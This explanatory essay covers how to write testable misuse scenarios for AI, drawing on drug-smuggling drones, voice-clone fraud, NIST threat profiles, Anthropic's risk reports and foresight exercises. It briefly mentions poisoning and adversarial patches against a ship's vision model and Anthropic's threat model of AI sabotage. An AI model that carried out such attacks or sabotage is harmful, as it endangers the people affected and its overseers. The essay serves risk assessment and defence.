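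Uncrewed boats also weaken deterrence. RUSI reports that US strikes on alleged drug boats killed at least 64 people between 2 September and 2 November 2025, and that the strikes were probably meant to frighten crews away from the route. When a boat has no crew, nobody aboard can be jailed or killed, and the people who sent it risk only the boat and its cargo.

The absence of a crew could occasionally help the police. On 12 November 2026, a crew member sank the first of the two boats that the French navy intercepted, according to CNN Chile's *Marina francesa intercepta semisumergible con toneladas de cocaína* (2026). The navy rescued four people but recovered only 146 kg of the several tonnes of cargo. An uncrewed boat would have nobody aboard to destroy the evidence, though traffickers could presumably install a way to sink it remotely.

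### Ranking a smuggler with criteria for attackers

Walter and colleagues recommend ranking threats by how easy the attack is, how much the attacker gains and what effects it has. They give no scale for these criteria and no rule for combining them. All three can apply to a smuggler, but they require different information.

How easily an attacker can succeed depends on the system's weaknesses. Walter and colleagues gave the changes to the camera image a low priority because the attacker would need access to Bauza's computer. A smuggler who owns the boat already has that access, so the ease of misuse depends instead on the price of the parts, the engineering skill required, and whether using a crewed boat would be simpler.

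Gain is the easiest criterion to transfer because drugs have a market price. But only the gain over using a crewed boat counts, and that may be far less than the full $45 million value of the cargo. The gain from adding AI is smaller still, since it is the value of the cargoes that would have been lost without AI, minus the cost of the software.

Effects are the hardest to assess because, unlike a collision, whose consequences are visible at the scene, a drug shipment harms people far from the boat, and the harm depends on how much more cocaine reaches them. The checklist makes this harder by equating gain with impact in the phrase "greatest gain (impact) to the attacker". An evaluator who ranks threats by that measure could leave out the victims entirely.

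Greater gain doesn't always mean greater harm, either. The CBS News report cites Henry Shuldiner, an investigator at the think tank InSight Crime, as saying that crews are hard to find for makeshift boats with a reputation as floating "coffins". In 2023, officials seized one off Colombia with two bodies aboard. Removing the crew would make smuggling more profitable and spare some of the smugglers' lives.

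### The question that would have found the smuggler

Walter and colleagues list the benefits of uncrewed ships as safer crews, lower wage and shipbuilding costs for operators, and cheaper cargo transport. An evaluator of civilian ship autonomy could ask who else would want these benefits and what they would carry.

Traffickers want every advantage that an uncrewed ship offers. A crew that stays ashore is safe from arrest as well as from drowning, and traffickers save on wages and don't have to pay a crew to keep quiet. Asking how traffickers might use the ship doesn't require any knowledge of the AI's weaknesses, but somebody has to treat the system's advantages as possible evidence of risk, which is the reverse of what testers do when they look for faults.

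In December 2023, the evaluator could have checked the answer against the Colombian and Spanish finds, which had already happened. RUSI notes that the US had also recognised uncrewed smuggling vessels as an emerging threat in 2021. Mark Barney, a US Coast Guard commander, warned at the time that the service had to prepare for them even if smugglers still found their existing methods better.

The question matters less for Bauza, a research vessel that traffickers are unlikely to get hold of, than for a company that plans to sell its navigation software to anyone with a boat. Asking it might not have prevented the Colombian case, in which the traffickers seem to have combined a purpose-built hull with widely available equipment.

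### Different remedies

Walter and colleagues suggest many defences against attacks on Bauza's AI. The table shows what some of these defences would do if a smuggler used the same software.

| Remedy | Effect on an attacker | Effect on a smuggler who uses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the training data and check it for tampering | Makes poisoning harder | None, except that the smuggler also gets a sound model |
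| Train the model to resist patches | Makes it harder to hide a ship from the AI | Makes the boat harder for a coast guard to confuse |
| Add other sensors to the camera | Forces the attacker to fool several sensors at once | May help the boat to navigate in poor visibility |
| Hide the model's confidence scores | Makes the model harder to probe or copy | None |

All four are sensible for Bauza's owners, and an evaluator shouldn't advise against them just because a smuggler might benefit too. But none would keep cocaine off an uncrewed boat.

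Remedies for smuggling have to affect the smuggler's access to the technology, the voyage or the people ashore. A company that sells ship autonomy could check its buyers and keep the ability to disable its software if it finds it on a smuggling boat. This would do little to stop traffickers who build their own systems from GPS devices, cameras and satellite antennas. A satellite provider might help with those, for instance by looking for terminals on known smuggling routes that don't belong to a registered vessel, but this would also put honest sailors under more surveillance.

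Colombia already punishes the use, construction, marketing, possession and transport of semi-submersibles with up to 14 years in prison, according to CBS News. The law applies even if no drugs are found. It also covers the builders, who matter more to an investigation when there is no crew, though police still have to find them. RUSI recommends more investment in technology to detect and stop the boats, and closer cooperation between countries.

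Some of that technology is also uncrewed. In *Navy's unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (2026), Williams reports that a US Navy surface drone detected a suspected smuggling vessel in October 2025 and tracked it until a warship could stop it. A general restriction on uncrewed boats could therefore make smugglers harder to catch, while a check on who is buying the software would let the navy keep using its drones.

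## How is a misuse scenario written so that it can be tested?

A testable misuse scenario names a misuser, the steps that lead to the harm and the AI's part in each step, precisely enough that someone could find out if it is false. RED-AI's line about considering misuse gives an evaluator nothing to test. Software engineers worked out much of the method for writing testable scenarios about 25 years ago, for online shops and a teaching laboratory.

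### Abuse cases and misuse cases

Software designers often plan a system as a set of use cases, each describing a complete interaction between the system and a user, such as withdrawing money from a cash machine. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted the technique to describe harm. An abuse case is a complete interaction that harms the system, one of its users, or someone else with a stake in it.

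Under this definition, an abuse case is complete only if it includes the harm. If an intruder learns the secret key that protects a message, nobody has been harmed yet, so this is not an abuse case. It becomes one when the intruder posts the key on a public website. By the same rule, a chatbot's forbidden answer is not a misuse scenario until somebody uses it to cause harm.

McDermott and Fox tried the method on a laboratory where students practise computer attacks over the internet. They describe each abuser's resources, skills and objectives. The "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on a target. The "Nazgul" has superior technical skills and an organisation's budget, and may spend 90 days. In one abuse case, the Script Kiddie breaks in and reads the exercises. They record the harm as the laboratory's users being responsible for making the intruder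 a more capable attacker, so this early method could already account for harm to people outside the laboratory.

Designers then try to refute each case by showing, through argument or a test, that the abuser it describes could not complete it. A short encryption key might be enough to refute a case about the Script Kiddie but not one about the Nazgul. Testers with the same skills and resources as the abuser can also attempt the abuse. The limits on the abuser's time and skill make refutation possible, since nobody can show that every conceivable attacker would fail.

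Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, developed a similar idea and a form for recording it. In their main example, a crook obtains the password of an online shop's operator. The form lists the crook's usual path and alternatives to it, the points where someone could prevent or detect the misuse, the worst outcome, and what each victim stands to lose. It also lists assumptions, such as that the operator logs in over the network, and the shop can block that route by making the assumption false.

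A misuse case lets the shop's owners set a requirement before anyone knows how to meet it. They only have to say what must not happen, and the designers decide how to prevent it. The exercise may also show the owners that they would do better to drop a convenient but unnecessary feature, because it makes a dangerous misuse possible and protecting against that misuse would be expensive.

Sindre and Opdahl noticed that many threats need only the system's normal functions. For example, a crook can flood a shop with fake customers by using the ordinary registration page repeatedly. But Sindre and Opdahl define a misuse case as a function that the system should not allow. This definition is hard to apply when the harmful function is also the useful one, as with navigation software that steers a boat the same way whether or not it carries cocaine.

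### NIST's threat profiles

NIST extends this kind of thinking to AI in its draft guidelines on misuse risk, which separate unauthorised access from unauthorised use. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the institute published a first draft in July 2024, heard from more than 70 experts, and released a second draft on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March. The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk and adds appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

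The first of its seven objectives is to identify potential misuse before developing the model. Because the model doesn't exist yet, the developer begins with proxy models, which are already in use and have similar capabilities. It collects evidence on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks in the real world, and how well their safeguards work. Less similar models can help too. If a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize that risk when it measures the new model.

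NIST wants developers to estimate how uncertain these forecasts are. The uncertainty depends on how far the planned model differs from the proxies and how reliable the evaluations of the proxies are. A developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability should consider testing more often during development and planning stronger safeguards.

The developer then writes a list of threat profiles, still before training. Each has four parts:

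- the actor who might misuse the model
- the chain of tasks that leads to harm
- the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task
- the harm itself

NIST points out that a misuser often has to complete a series of tasks, and the model helps with only some of them. Others may require laboratory equipment, a means of distribution or legally controlled materials. A profile that lists only the tasks a model does well will make the misuse look easier than it is, so NIST recommends basing profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion.

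Finally, the developer assesses the likelihood and impact of each profile. It has to consider how many misusers there are, what motivates them, what tools they already have, and what barriers remain. NIST also suggests keeping a comparison of past assessments with what the proxy models did once people were using them, so that the developer can find out if its scenarios are wrong. For example, if it predicted a wave of fraud from an earlier model and none came, it has to explain why before predicting another.

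### From a threat model to a risk scenario

A threat profile can still be too broad to test. "A criminal group" might mean two teenagers or a syndicate with its own programmers. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, deal with this by distinguishing a threat model from a risk scenario. A threat model, in their sense, is a category of danger, for example that AI lets developers with no background in security create automated attack tools. A risk scenario is a particular instance of it, with details such as the type of target and the time frame. (The Japan AI Safety Institute uses "risk scenario" in a different sense.)

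Gekker and colleagues begin with the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year, the official's own state, and developers who work at the infrastructure they might attack.

Each restriction makes the test smaller. A state without nuclear plants doesn't need a nuclear scenario. An employee already knows something about the target, so it hardly matters whether the AI can research it from outside. Gekker and colleagues look for capabilities that remove a bottleneck, solve the hardest part of the task or let a misuser work on a much larger scale. They end up with one critical capability, helping the employee move from computer to computer inside the network while still being able to run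 malicious code.

The evaluators then set a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. In the example, the AI reaches it if standard security software would probably not detect the attack. A good threshold is reasonably easy to measure and clearly connected to the threat, and experts seeing the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues recommend having any argument about the threshold before the test. Their advice is based on practice, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it experimentally.

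### A worked example: fraud with a cloned voice

The statement "Criminals could use voice cloning to commit fraud" is true, but a tester can't use it because a single case anywhere would confirm it and no test result could refute it.

A tester could use this invented scenario. Two fraudsters with no technical training phone grandparents, pretend to be a grandchild who has had an accident, and ask for $4,000. They copy the grandchildren's voices using an ordinary paid account with a company that sells synthetic voices. The company's terms forbid copying a voice without the speaker's consent, so this is unauthorised use in NIST's sense. The victims are the grandparents, who lose the money and have never dealt with the company, and the grandchildren.

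| Task | Does the voice service help? | Alternative without it | What would count against the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a grandparent's number and a grandchild's name | No | The same search | The fraudsters can rarely match the two |
| Get a recording of the grandchild | No | Do without one | Few grandchildren have a usable recording online |
| Copy the voice | Yes | A free downloadable model | The service rejects nearly all recordings made without consent |
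| Hold a conversation in that voice | Yes, if it replies fast enough | Sob, or blame a bad line | Delays give the caller away |
| Persuade the grandparent to pay | Perhaps | Rely on the story alone | Grandparents pay no more often than when they hear the fraudster's own voice |
| Collect the money | No | The same method | Banks stop most of the payments |

The service helps directly with only two of the six tasks, and the fraudsters have an alternative to it for both. The fraud is certainly possible without AI, so the scenario has to state what the AI adds. The vague sentence can now be made testable: "In the next year, two fraudsters who have no technical training, but who have a standard account with this service and a public recording of the grandchild, could get at least twice as many grandparents to agree to pay as they could with their own voices."

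Suppose 4 in 100 grandparents agree to pay when the fraudsters use their own voices. The scenario then predicts that at least 8 in 100 will agree when the fraudsters use the cloned voice. Testers who simulated 100 calls of each kind could easily get 4 and 8 by chance, even if the cloned voice made no difference. They would need about 550 calls of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 4% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level.

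If the cloned voice also persuades 4 in 100, it provides no uplift, and the company may be worrying about the wrong thing. If it persuades 8 in 100 but a free downloadable model does equally well, the uplift is real but the service adds little marginal risk. Closing the fraudsters' account would then delay them by an afternoon. If the service rejects every recording, the scenario fails for this service but may hold for a less careful competitor.

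These results apply only to two unskilled people using one service, so none of them would show that cloned-voice fraud is harmless. A gang with its own programmer would need a separate scenario.

Sindre and Opdahl's form is also useful here because the scenario assumes that the grandparent doesn't check who is calling. That assumption is false if the grandparent hangs up and calls the grandchild's usual number, however convincing the voice is. The company's service must not copy anyone's voice without their consent, and its engineers can then decide how to verify that consent.

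### Anthropic's threat models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly reports on the catastrophic risks of its work. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the chapter on sabotage by AI systems has a threat model with fixed parts: the threat, the role of AI, the potential size of the impact, its likelihood, and why the company prioritizes it. The company then describes the relevant models, their capabilities and its safeguards.

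It estimates both the marginal risk, which Anthropic measures against other developers' systems, and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate is needed because, if several companies were equally dangerous, each could look at its marginal risk and conclude that it adds almost nothing.

Anthropic's August report has much the same layout, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary that quotes the report at length. The August report has three main threat models: AI systems that cause serious harm on their own, AI that automates research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons, which is the only one of the three that is mainly about misuse.

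Anthropic divides the weapons threat by whether the weapon is new and how well-resourced the misuser is. It assumes that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons without AI, so for known weapons it worries about less-resourced misusers. With new weapons, AI might help even a well-resourced group. As in the voice example, this compares AI with existing alternatives. The blogger objects that making a weapon much easier to produce matters even if the group could have produced it anyway.

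For new weapons, Anthropic describes a chain of three steps and gives each a probability: a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor tries to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successfully developed weapon is used or escapes by accident.

Because the steps are explicit, an outsider can dispute them one at a time. In the commentary, thezvi asks how many threat actors there are, and whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much the AI helps. In NIST's terms, these questions concern the actor and the model's relevance to each task. The figures would fit about ten actors, since multiplying the highest values gives 1 in 500 for each actor and the overall upper estimate is 1 in 50 per decade.

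Anthropic has also changed the threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic judges that its models may already give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

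The new wording may be easier to test, since evaluators could compare a team that has the model with a team that has the expert. But thezvi worries that it leaves out other ways AI could help. A model that saves experts years of work without replacing any of them might never satisfy the new wording. Even if the new wording is better, adopting it when models may already satisfy the old one is likely to cause the dispute that Gekker and colleagues wanted to have before the test.

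### When is the list long enough?

A set of well-written scenarios can still omit the misuse that actually happens. NIST asks developers to record how they chose their threat profiles, why they consider the coverage adequate and how they will add new ones, but it does not specify how many profiles are enough.

Designers of an ordinary program can look for misuse scenarios by working through its functions. Sindre and Opdahl start with the normal use cases, because a system with no uses cannot be misused. McDermott and Fox go through the legitimate users and add a malicious version of any who might do harm, such as a "Malicious Student" who copies another student's work. They then add outsiders and ask users and customers what is missing. They warn that customers can be sensitive to suggestions that insiders might be a threat.

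This is much harder with a general-purpose model, because people may use it in ways its developer never considered. The developer can compare the list with a catalogue compiled by someone else. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched a year of Anthropic's investigations into AI misuse with MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques. A developer could also search the database for techniques missing from its scenarios. The database covers only cyberattacks, so the developer would need other sources for surveillance or weapons.

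Records of actual misuse provide another check. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Of these, only biological misuse has its own threat model in the August risk report. This is partly deliberate, because the risk reports are about catastrophes and Anthropic handles other harms under separate policies. Even so, thezvi finds it odd to leave out cyberattacks and fears that a short list of named threats will draw attention away from the rest.

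Outside reviewers can find gaps within a scenario as well as missing scenarios. Anthropic's February report listed automated R&D as a topic, but *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, argues that the report's path to harm was too narrow because it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

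Judging a list by how well the developer has prepared for the threats on it is also a mistake. thezvi argues that defences against eight known threats are little evidence of protection against an unexpected one, unless the developer designed the defences without using those eight. A developer could approximate this by having outsiders write their own list without seeing the company's, perhaps in a foresight exercise.

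The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing from both. Suppose the developer has 30 scenarios, the outsiders have 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The developer has thought of three-quarters of the outsiders' scenarios. If its 30 scenarios are also three-quarters of all those worth including, the total is about 40. The two lists contain 35 different scenarios, so about five are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because people who read the same news tend to think of the same misuses.

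A list of misuse scenarios can be too long. McDermott and Fox see no point in having two cases of password theft that differ only in the software the thief types commands into. It makes sense to split a scenario in two when the versions would need different tests or remedies.

For some kinds of misuse, evaluators may be able to list nearly everything they need to check. thezvi is sceptical about listing all the ways an AI system might go wrong by itself, but is more open to the idea that weapons production has a fixed set of bottlenecks that evaluators can list and check. Fraud has no such fixed set, because any believable story can work.

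### How much of a scenario to publish

A scenario with enough detail to test may also give a reader enough detail to carry out the misuse. The usual response is graded disclosure, giving different readers different amounts of detail. NIST suggests that a developer might share the most sensitive documentation only with the appropriate national security authorities.

In the public version of one of its risk reports, Anthropic removed passages that it thought would increase the risk of misuse. Its internal Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees more broadly could read the full text, and the company promised access to some external reviewers. It asks all of these reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. This matters because Anthropic also removes commercially sensitive information, and any company may be tempted to treat embarrassing details as dangerous.

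In the voice example, the public version could describe the fraudsters, the story they tell and the advice to ring the grandchild back. It would leave out which services accept a recording without proof of consent and how the fraudsters get past the checks at the others, since the testers and the companies need those details but grandparents don't.

The decision to publish a detail, much like the decision to release a model, depends on how much it adds to what misusers already know. Fraudsters already know that people will pay to help a relative, so keeping the outline of such a scam secret would mainly hurt potential victims. With a new kind of weapon, even the outline might be too much. The decision can also change over time. Sindre and Opdahl give the example of an attack that the designers considered unlikely until somebody posted full instructions online. Secrecy then protects nobody,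 and the designers should raise their estimate of the risk and review the defences.

Secrecy also means fewer people can notice mistakes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it has not. A developer can at least publish its thresholds and results while withholding the steps. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute" without learning anything about how to make a weapon.

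## How are misuses of a new technology foreseen?

NIST tells developers to base their threat profiles partly on how people have misused similar systems. This helps little when a technology is so new that hardly anyone has misused it, or so different from its predecessors that their misuse is a poor guide. In those cases, someone has to imagine the misuse. Governments and researchers have tried describing whole futures and looking for misuses in them, asking panels of specialists what criminals might do, and supposing that a disaster has happened and working out what could have caused it.

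### A future, and a story inside it

A planning scenario describes a possible future to help people prepare decisions. It covers matters such as how capable AI systems are, who controls them and how well countries cooperate. A misuse scenario describes one kind of misuser causing one kind of harm, and a planning scenario can include hundreds of misuse scenarios.

The planning scenario supplies the assumptions about access, capability and defences that the misuse scenario needs. The two fraudsters, for example, copy a grandchild's voice with an ordinary paid account and ask the grandparents for money. Their plan works only if anyone can open such an account, the copy is good enough to fool a relative, and neither the company nor the bank stops them. Any of these assumptions could be wrong in five years. An evaluator who writes the misuse scenario without choosing a planning scenario will probably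 assume that the world stays as it is.

### Five futures for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) shows how planners construct possible futures. The office, which advises ministers on science, developed the scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. They concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

The office and its experts first listed 27 factors that were both important and hard to predict, including the level of AI misuse. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and the geopolitical context. For each, they described two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as tight control of AI by large companies or open access for almost everyone.

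Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that made little sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for five that were diverse and interesting, and the office wrote a full story for each, including imagined turning points in 2025.

The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for safety means safer systems.

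| Future | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation | Misuse in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Severe attacks, at first by a few fast-moving groups |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Limited |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | So much that the authorities struggle to cope |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Mostly a fear of what would happen if criminals got access |
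| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Relatively low, but with some vulnerable victims |

Misuse dominates the "Wild West" scenario, although its AI is only moderately capable. Large companies, start-ups, volunteers and authoritarian states all supply AI systems, so misusers have many alternatives to the mainstream AI companies, whose safeguards are fairly effective. Criminals buy add-ons for free language models to help with phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) and identity theft. Voices are easy to clone accurately, and foreign states steal trade secrets on a large scale. The police can seldom reach offenders abroad.

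In Unpredictable Advanced AI, misuse is rarer and more dangerous. Independent developers release powerful AI agents that anyone can download and adapt. The large companies catch up within weeks, but by then hostile groups have the agents too. By 2030, intelligence services know that terrorists are using them to develop biological weapons.

The two futures with the worst misuse are the only two with open access. This is not evidence that open models cause misuse, because the experts built that connection into the stories. They considered open access and weaker safety a natural combination, and they may well be right.

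The office deliberately included no largely favourable future. It also left out any new action by the UK government, so that officials could test their own policies against each future. Anyone who takes a misuse scenario from the "Wild West" therefore also assumes that the government has done nothing new about fraud. That assumption is useful for testing what a new law might achieve, but it would exaggerate the harm in an ordinary forecast.

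### The same fraud in two of the futures

The voice fraud is possible in both "Wild West" and "AI Disappoints", but the fraudsters' situation is very different in each. The stories don't discuss this fraud, so some entries in the table are inferences from them.

| What the fraud depends on | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing copy of the voice | Easy for anyone to make | Possible, but the tools are temperamental |
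| Access to a tool | Many suppliers, some of them serving criminals | Mostly large companies, which can close an account |
| Weak defences | The police have far more cases than they can handle | The police have fewer cases, and safety research has had time to advance |
| A trusting grandparent | Less likely, because so many people know a victim | More likely |

The factor in the last row makes each call less likely to work in the "Wild West", but the fraud can still have more victims there if fraudsters make more calls. Suppose, with invented figures, that they make 20,000 such calls a day in the "Wild West" and 5 in 100 grandparents pay, while in AI Disappoints they make 2,000 calls a day and 8 in 100 pay. The fraud then has 1,000 victims a day in the "Wild West", about six times the 160 in AI Disappoints.

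The choice of future also affects which remedies are worthwhile. In "AI Disappoints", a voice-cloning company that requires proof of the speaker's consent could prevent much of the fraud, because fraudsters have few other suppliers. In the "Wild West", they would quickly switch to another one. Total harm is greater in that future, but any one careful company adds almost no risk.

Advising grandparents to hang up and ring the grandchild back works in both futures. The Government Office for Science recommends finding such measures by stress-testing, which means checking a policy against every scenario to see where it fails. Officials then don't have to agree on which future is coming before they start on the measures that work in all of them.

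### Asking what AI would make easier

A planning scenario describes the world a misuser would work in, but someone still has to think of the misuses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) began with what AI could already do. The report grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among others.

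"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) considered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. It looked for ways AI might make existing threats cheaper and so more common, make new threats possible, or change the character of threats, for instance by making attackers harder to identify.

They applied this to digital, physical and political security. Their digital examples include spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one victim. Such messages work better than a standard letter, but each takes time to research and write, so a fraudster can either reach many people or convince a few. With AI doing the research and writing, the fraudster can send tailored messages to many people. The physical examples include a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, which people could not realistically steer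 by hand. In politics, a government that can already record its citizens' conversations could use AI to analyse them all.

In each case, a shortage of human labour or skill had limited what the misuser could do. An evaluator can look for such shortages even when no misuse has been recorded. Someone reasoning this way would have foreseen that uncrewed ships could be used to smuggle drugs.

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". This covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse. Their report does not cover unintended harm, indirect threats such as mass unemployment, or dangers that arise between parties with no malicious intent, such as companies neglecting safety to beat their competitors. They still call these threats real and urgent.

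The exclusions kept the subject manageable, but some of the excluded developments would affect misuse. People who lose their jobs to AI might be more willing to commit fraud, and companies racing each other might release models with weaker safeguards. A planning scenario can include both developments, which is a good reason to use the two methods together.

The five-year limit has a similar drawback, since a government that needs ten years to replace an insecure payment system would want to look further ahead. The limit does keep the discussion close to technology that specialists can examine, and it means the forecasts can be checked within a reasonable time. Some of the forecast misuses have since occurred.

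### Ranking crimes with sticky notes

In February 2019, Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London invited 31 people to a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector (including the police and the defence ministry's laboratory), and seven from private companies. They considered possible crimes up to 15 years ahead. The organisers had already collected examples from research papers, news reports and fiction, and the participants could add their own. An act didn't have to be illegal yet to be included, because the law might change.

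The participants worked in mixed groups of four to six. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns from least to most worrying. The columns held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes, so a group could put only one crime at each extreme. The groups therefore avoided long arguments about the order of the crimes in the middle.

Each group filled in four grids, one for each criterion:

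- the harm to victims or society
- the criminal's profit, which could be money or another aim such as spreading terror
- how achievable the crime was
- how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable

The organisers merged similar crimes, which left 18, and averaged the groups' ratings. They then added achievability to difficulty of defeat, added harm to profit, and ranked each crime by the lower of the two totals (*AI-enabled future crime*, 2020).

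Ranking crimes by the lower total prevents a dramatic outcome from making up for an unworkable plan. Suppose a crime scores 2.5 for harm and 2 for profit, but −1 for achievability and −1 for difficulty of defeat. Its totals are 4.5 and −2, so its final score is −2. A minor fraud that scores 0.5 on every criterion has two totals of 1, so its final score is 1. If the organisers had added all four scores together, the first crime would have ranked higher, with 2.5 against the fraud's 2.

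The university's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), reports that fake audio and video ranked first, though it counts 20 crimes rather than 18. The others in the highest group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. The organisers advise treating crimes in the same group as equally worrying because the groups of participants didn't always agree.

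The grid only ranks the crimes against each other. Some crime has to occupy the most worrying square and another the least worrying, whether all 16 are trivial or disastrous. A police force could use the ranking to decide which crimes to look at first, but not how much to spend on AI crime altogether.

### Starting from the disaster

In a pre-mortem, planners suppose that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. Stephen Casper and colleagues used this approach in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. They suppose that terrorists have used AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and examine the evidence on how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could contribute to it.

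Participants in the UCL exercise thought mainly about what criminals would do. In a pre-mortem of this kind, people look instead for decisions by non-criminals who could still decide otherwise, at any point from a model's development to its use. The method resembles backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting to officials, but Casper and colleagues start from a future that nobody in government wants.

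The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions are more unusual because events could contradict them, for instance about the kind of attacker or the kind of model, whereas a planning scenario can't be wrong because its writers never said it would happen.

Nobody can fully score predictions about the first attack until it has happened. Even then, nine predictions about a single event are not independent tests, because several could fail together if the authors have misjudged the type of attacker. People may also disagree about whether an attack counts, since it may be unclear whether the attackers needed the AI, as with the Binance theft. It would help to settle in advance how much the AI has to contribute for an attack to count.

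### Vivid stories

All these methods produce stories. Every detail added to a story makes it less likely, yet detailed stories tend to seem more likely than vague ones. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 33% chance of happening.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes possible catastrophes from human decisions about very advanced AI. In one story, "60 Second War", tension over Taiwan leads to an arms race, a Chinese invasion and a war fought with biological weapons, drone swarms and new nuclear arms. Martin scores scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance that they would end in an existential catastrophe, and explains that the scores rest on initial intuition rather than rigorous evidence, which a reader who remembers the war and its score may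 forget.

Martin tells the stories so that everyone has the same risk in mind, which is a fair reason. Testers need details too, but they should use those details to find out whether the story is wrong, never as a reason to believe it.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026) argues that many of the threats analysts expect from AI remain hypothetical and often come from speculation about the worst case. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Similarly, drug traffickers who could build uncrewed boats still mostly send crews. A panel could therefore ask of every story whether the misuser has a simpler way to get the same result.

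However, the historical preference for simple tools is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because a sophisticated tool can still be cheap and easy to use. Cloning a voice once took a specialist, but a fraudster can now do it with a recording and an account on a voice-cloning service.

### What a panel doesn't think of

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that the main weakness in estimating catastrophic harm from AI is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes in the first place. Analysts tend to infer future risks from past experience alone, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and colleagues propose generating and refining scenarios systematically, and combining them with quantitative analysis to judge how much weight each deserves.

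Experts sometimes know that their lists are incomplete. Martin reports on a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide their probability for an AI catastrophe among five named scenarios and "Other". The median researcher gave "Other" 20%. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7.

The usual remedy is a mixed panel, and Brundage and colleagues recommend involving more kinds of people in the discussion. The UCL workshop did mix professions, and its groups rated the crimes independently, so one persuasive speaker could not sway them all. But most of the 31 participants worked in the UK, and the organisers chose the themes. They also briefed everyone before each session, which made participants likely to overlook the same things.

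Misuses are harder to foresee in haste. The Government Office for Science prepared its 2023 scenarios quickly for the summit, and acknowledges that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives as a result. In a companion paper, it thanks over 50 experts for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines".

### Spectacular harm and common harm

The UCL participants put AI-assisted stalking among the crimes of least concern. According to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*, this was because stalking, "although extremely damaging to individuals, could not operate at scale". A stalker usually has one victim, but the right software might let a single blackmailer target thousands of people.

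This counts the victims of each offender, but the harm to society depends on the victims of all offenders together. If 10,000 stalkers each use the same tool against one person, they harm as many people as one blackmailer with 10,000 victims, and the police have 10,000 offenders to find. Caldwell points out in the same article that criminals can share, repeat and sell digital crimes, which applies to a stalker's software as much as a blackmailer's. Someone who works at a women's refuge might have noticed this, but the published breakdown of participants has no category for organisations that support victims.

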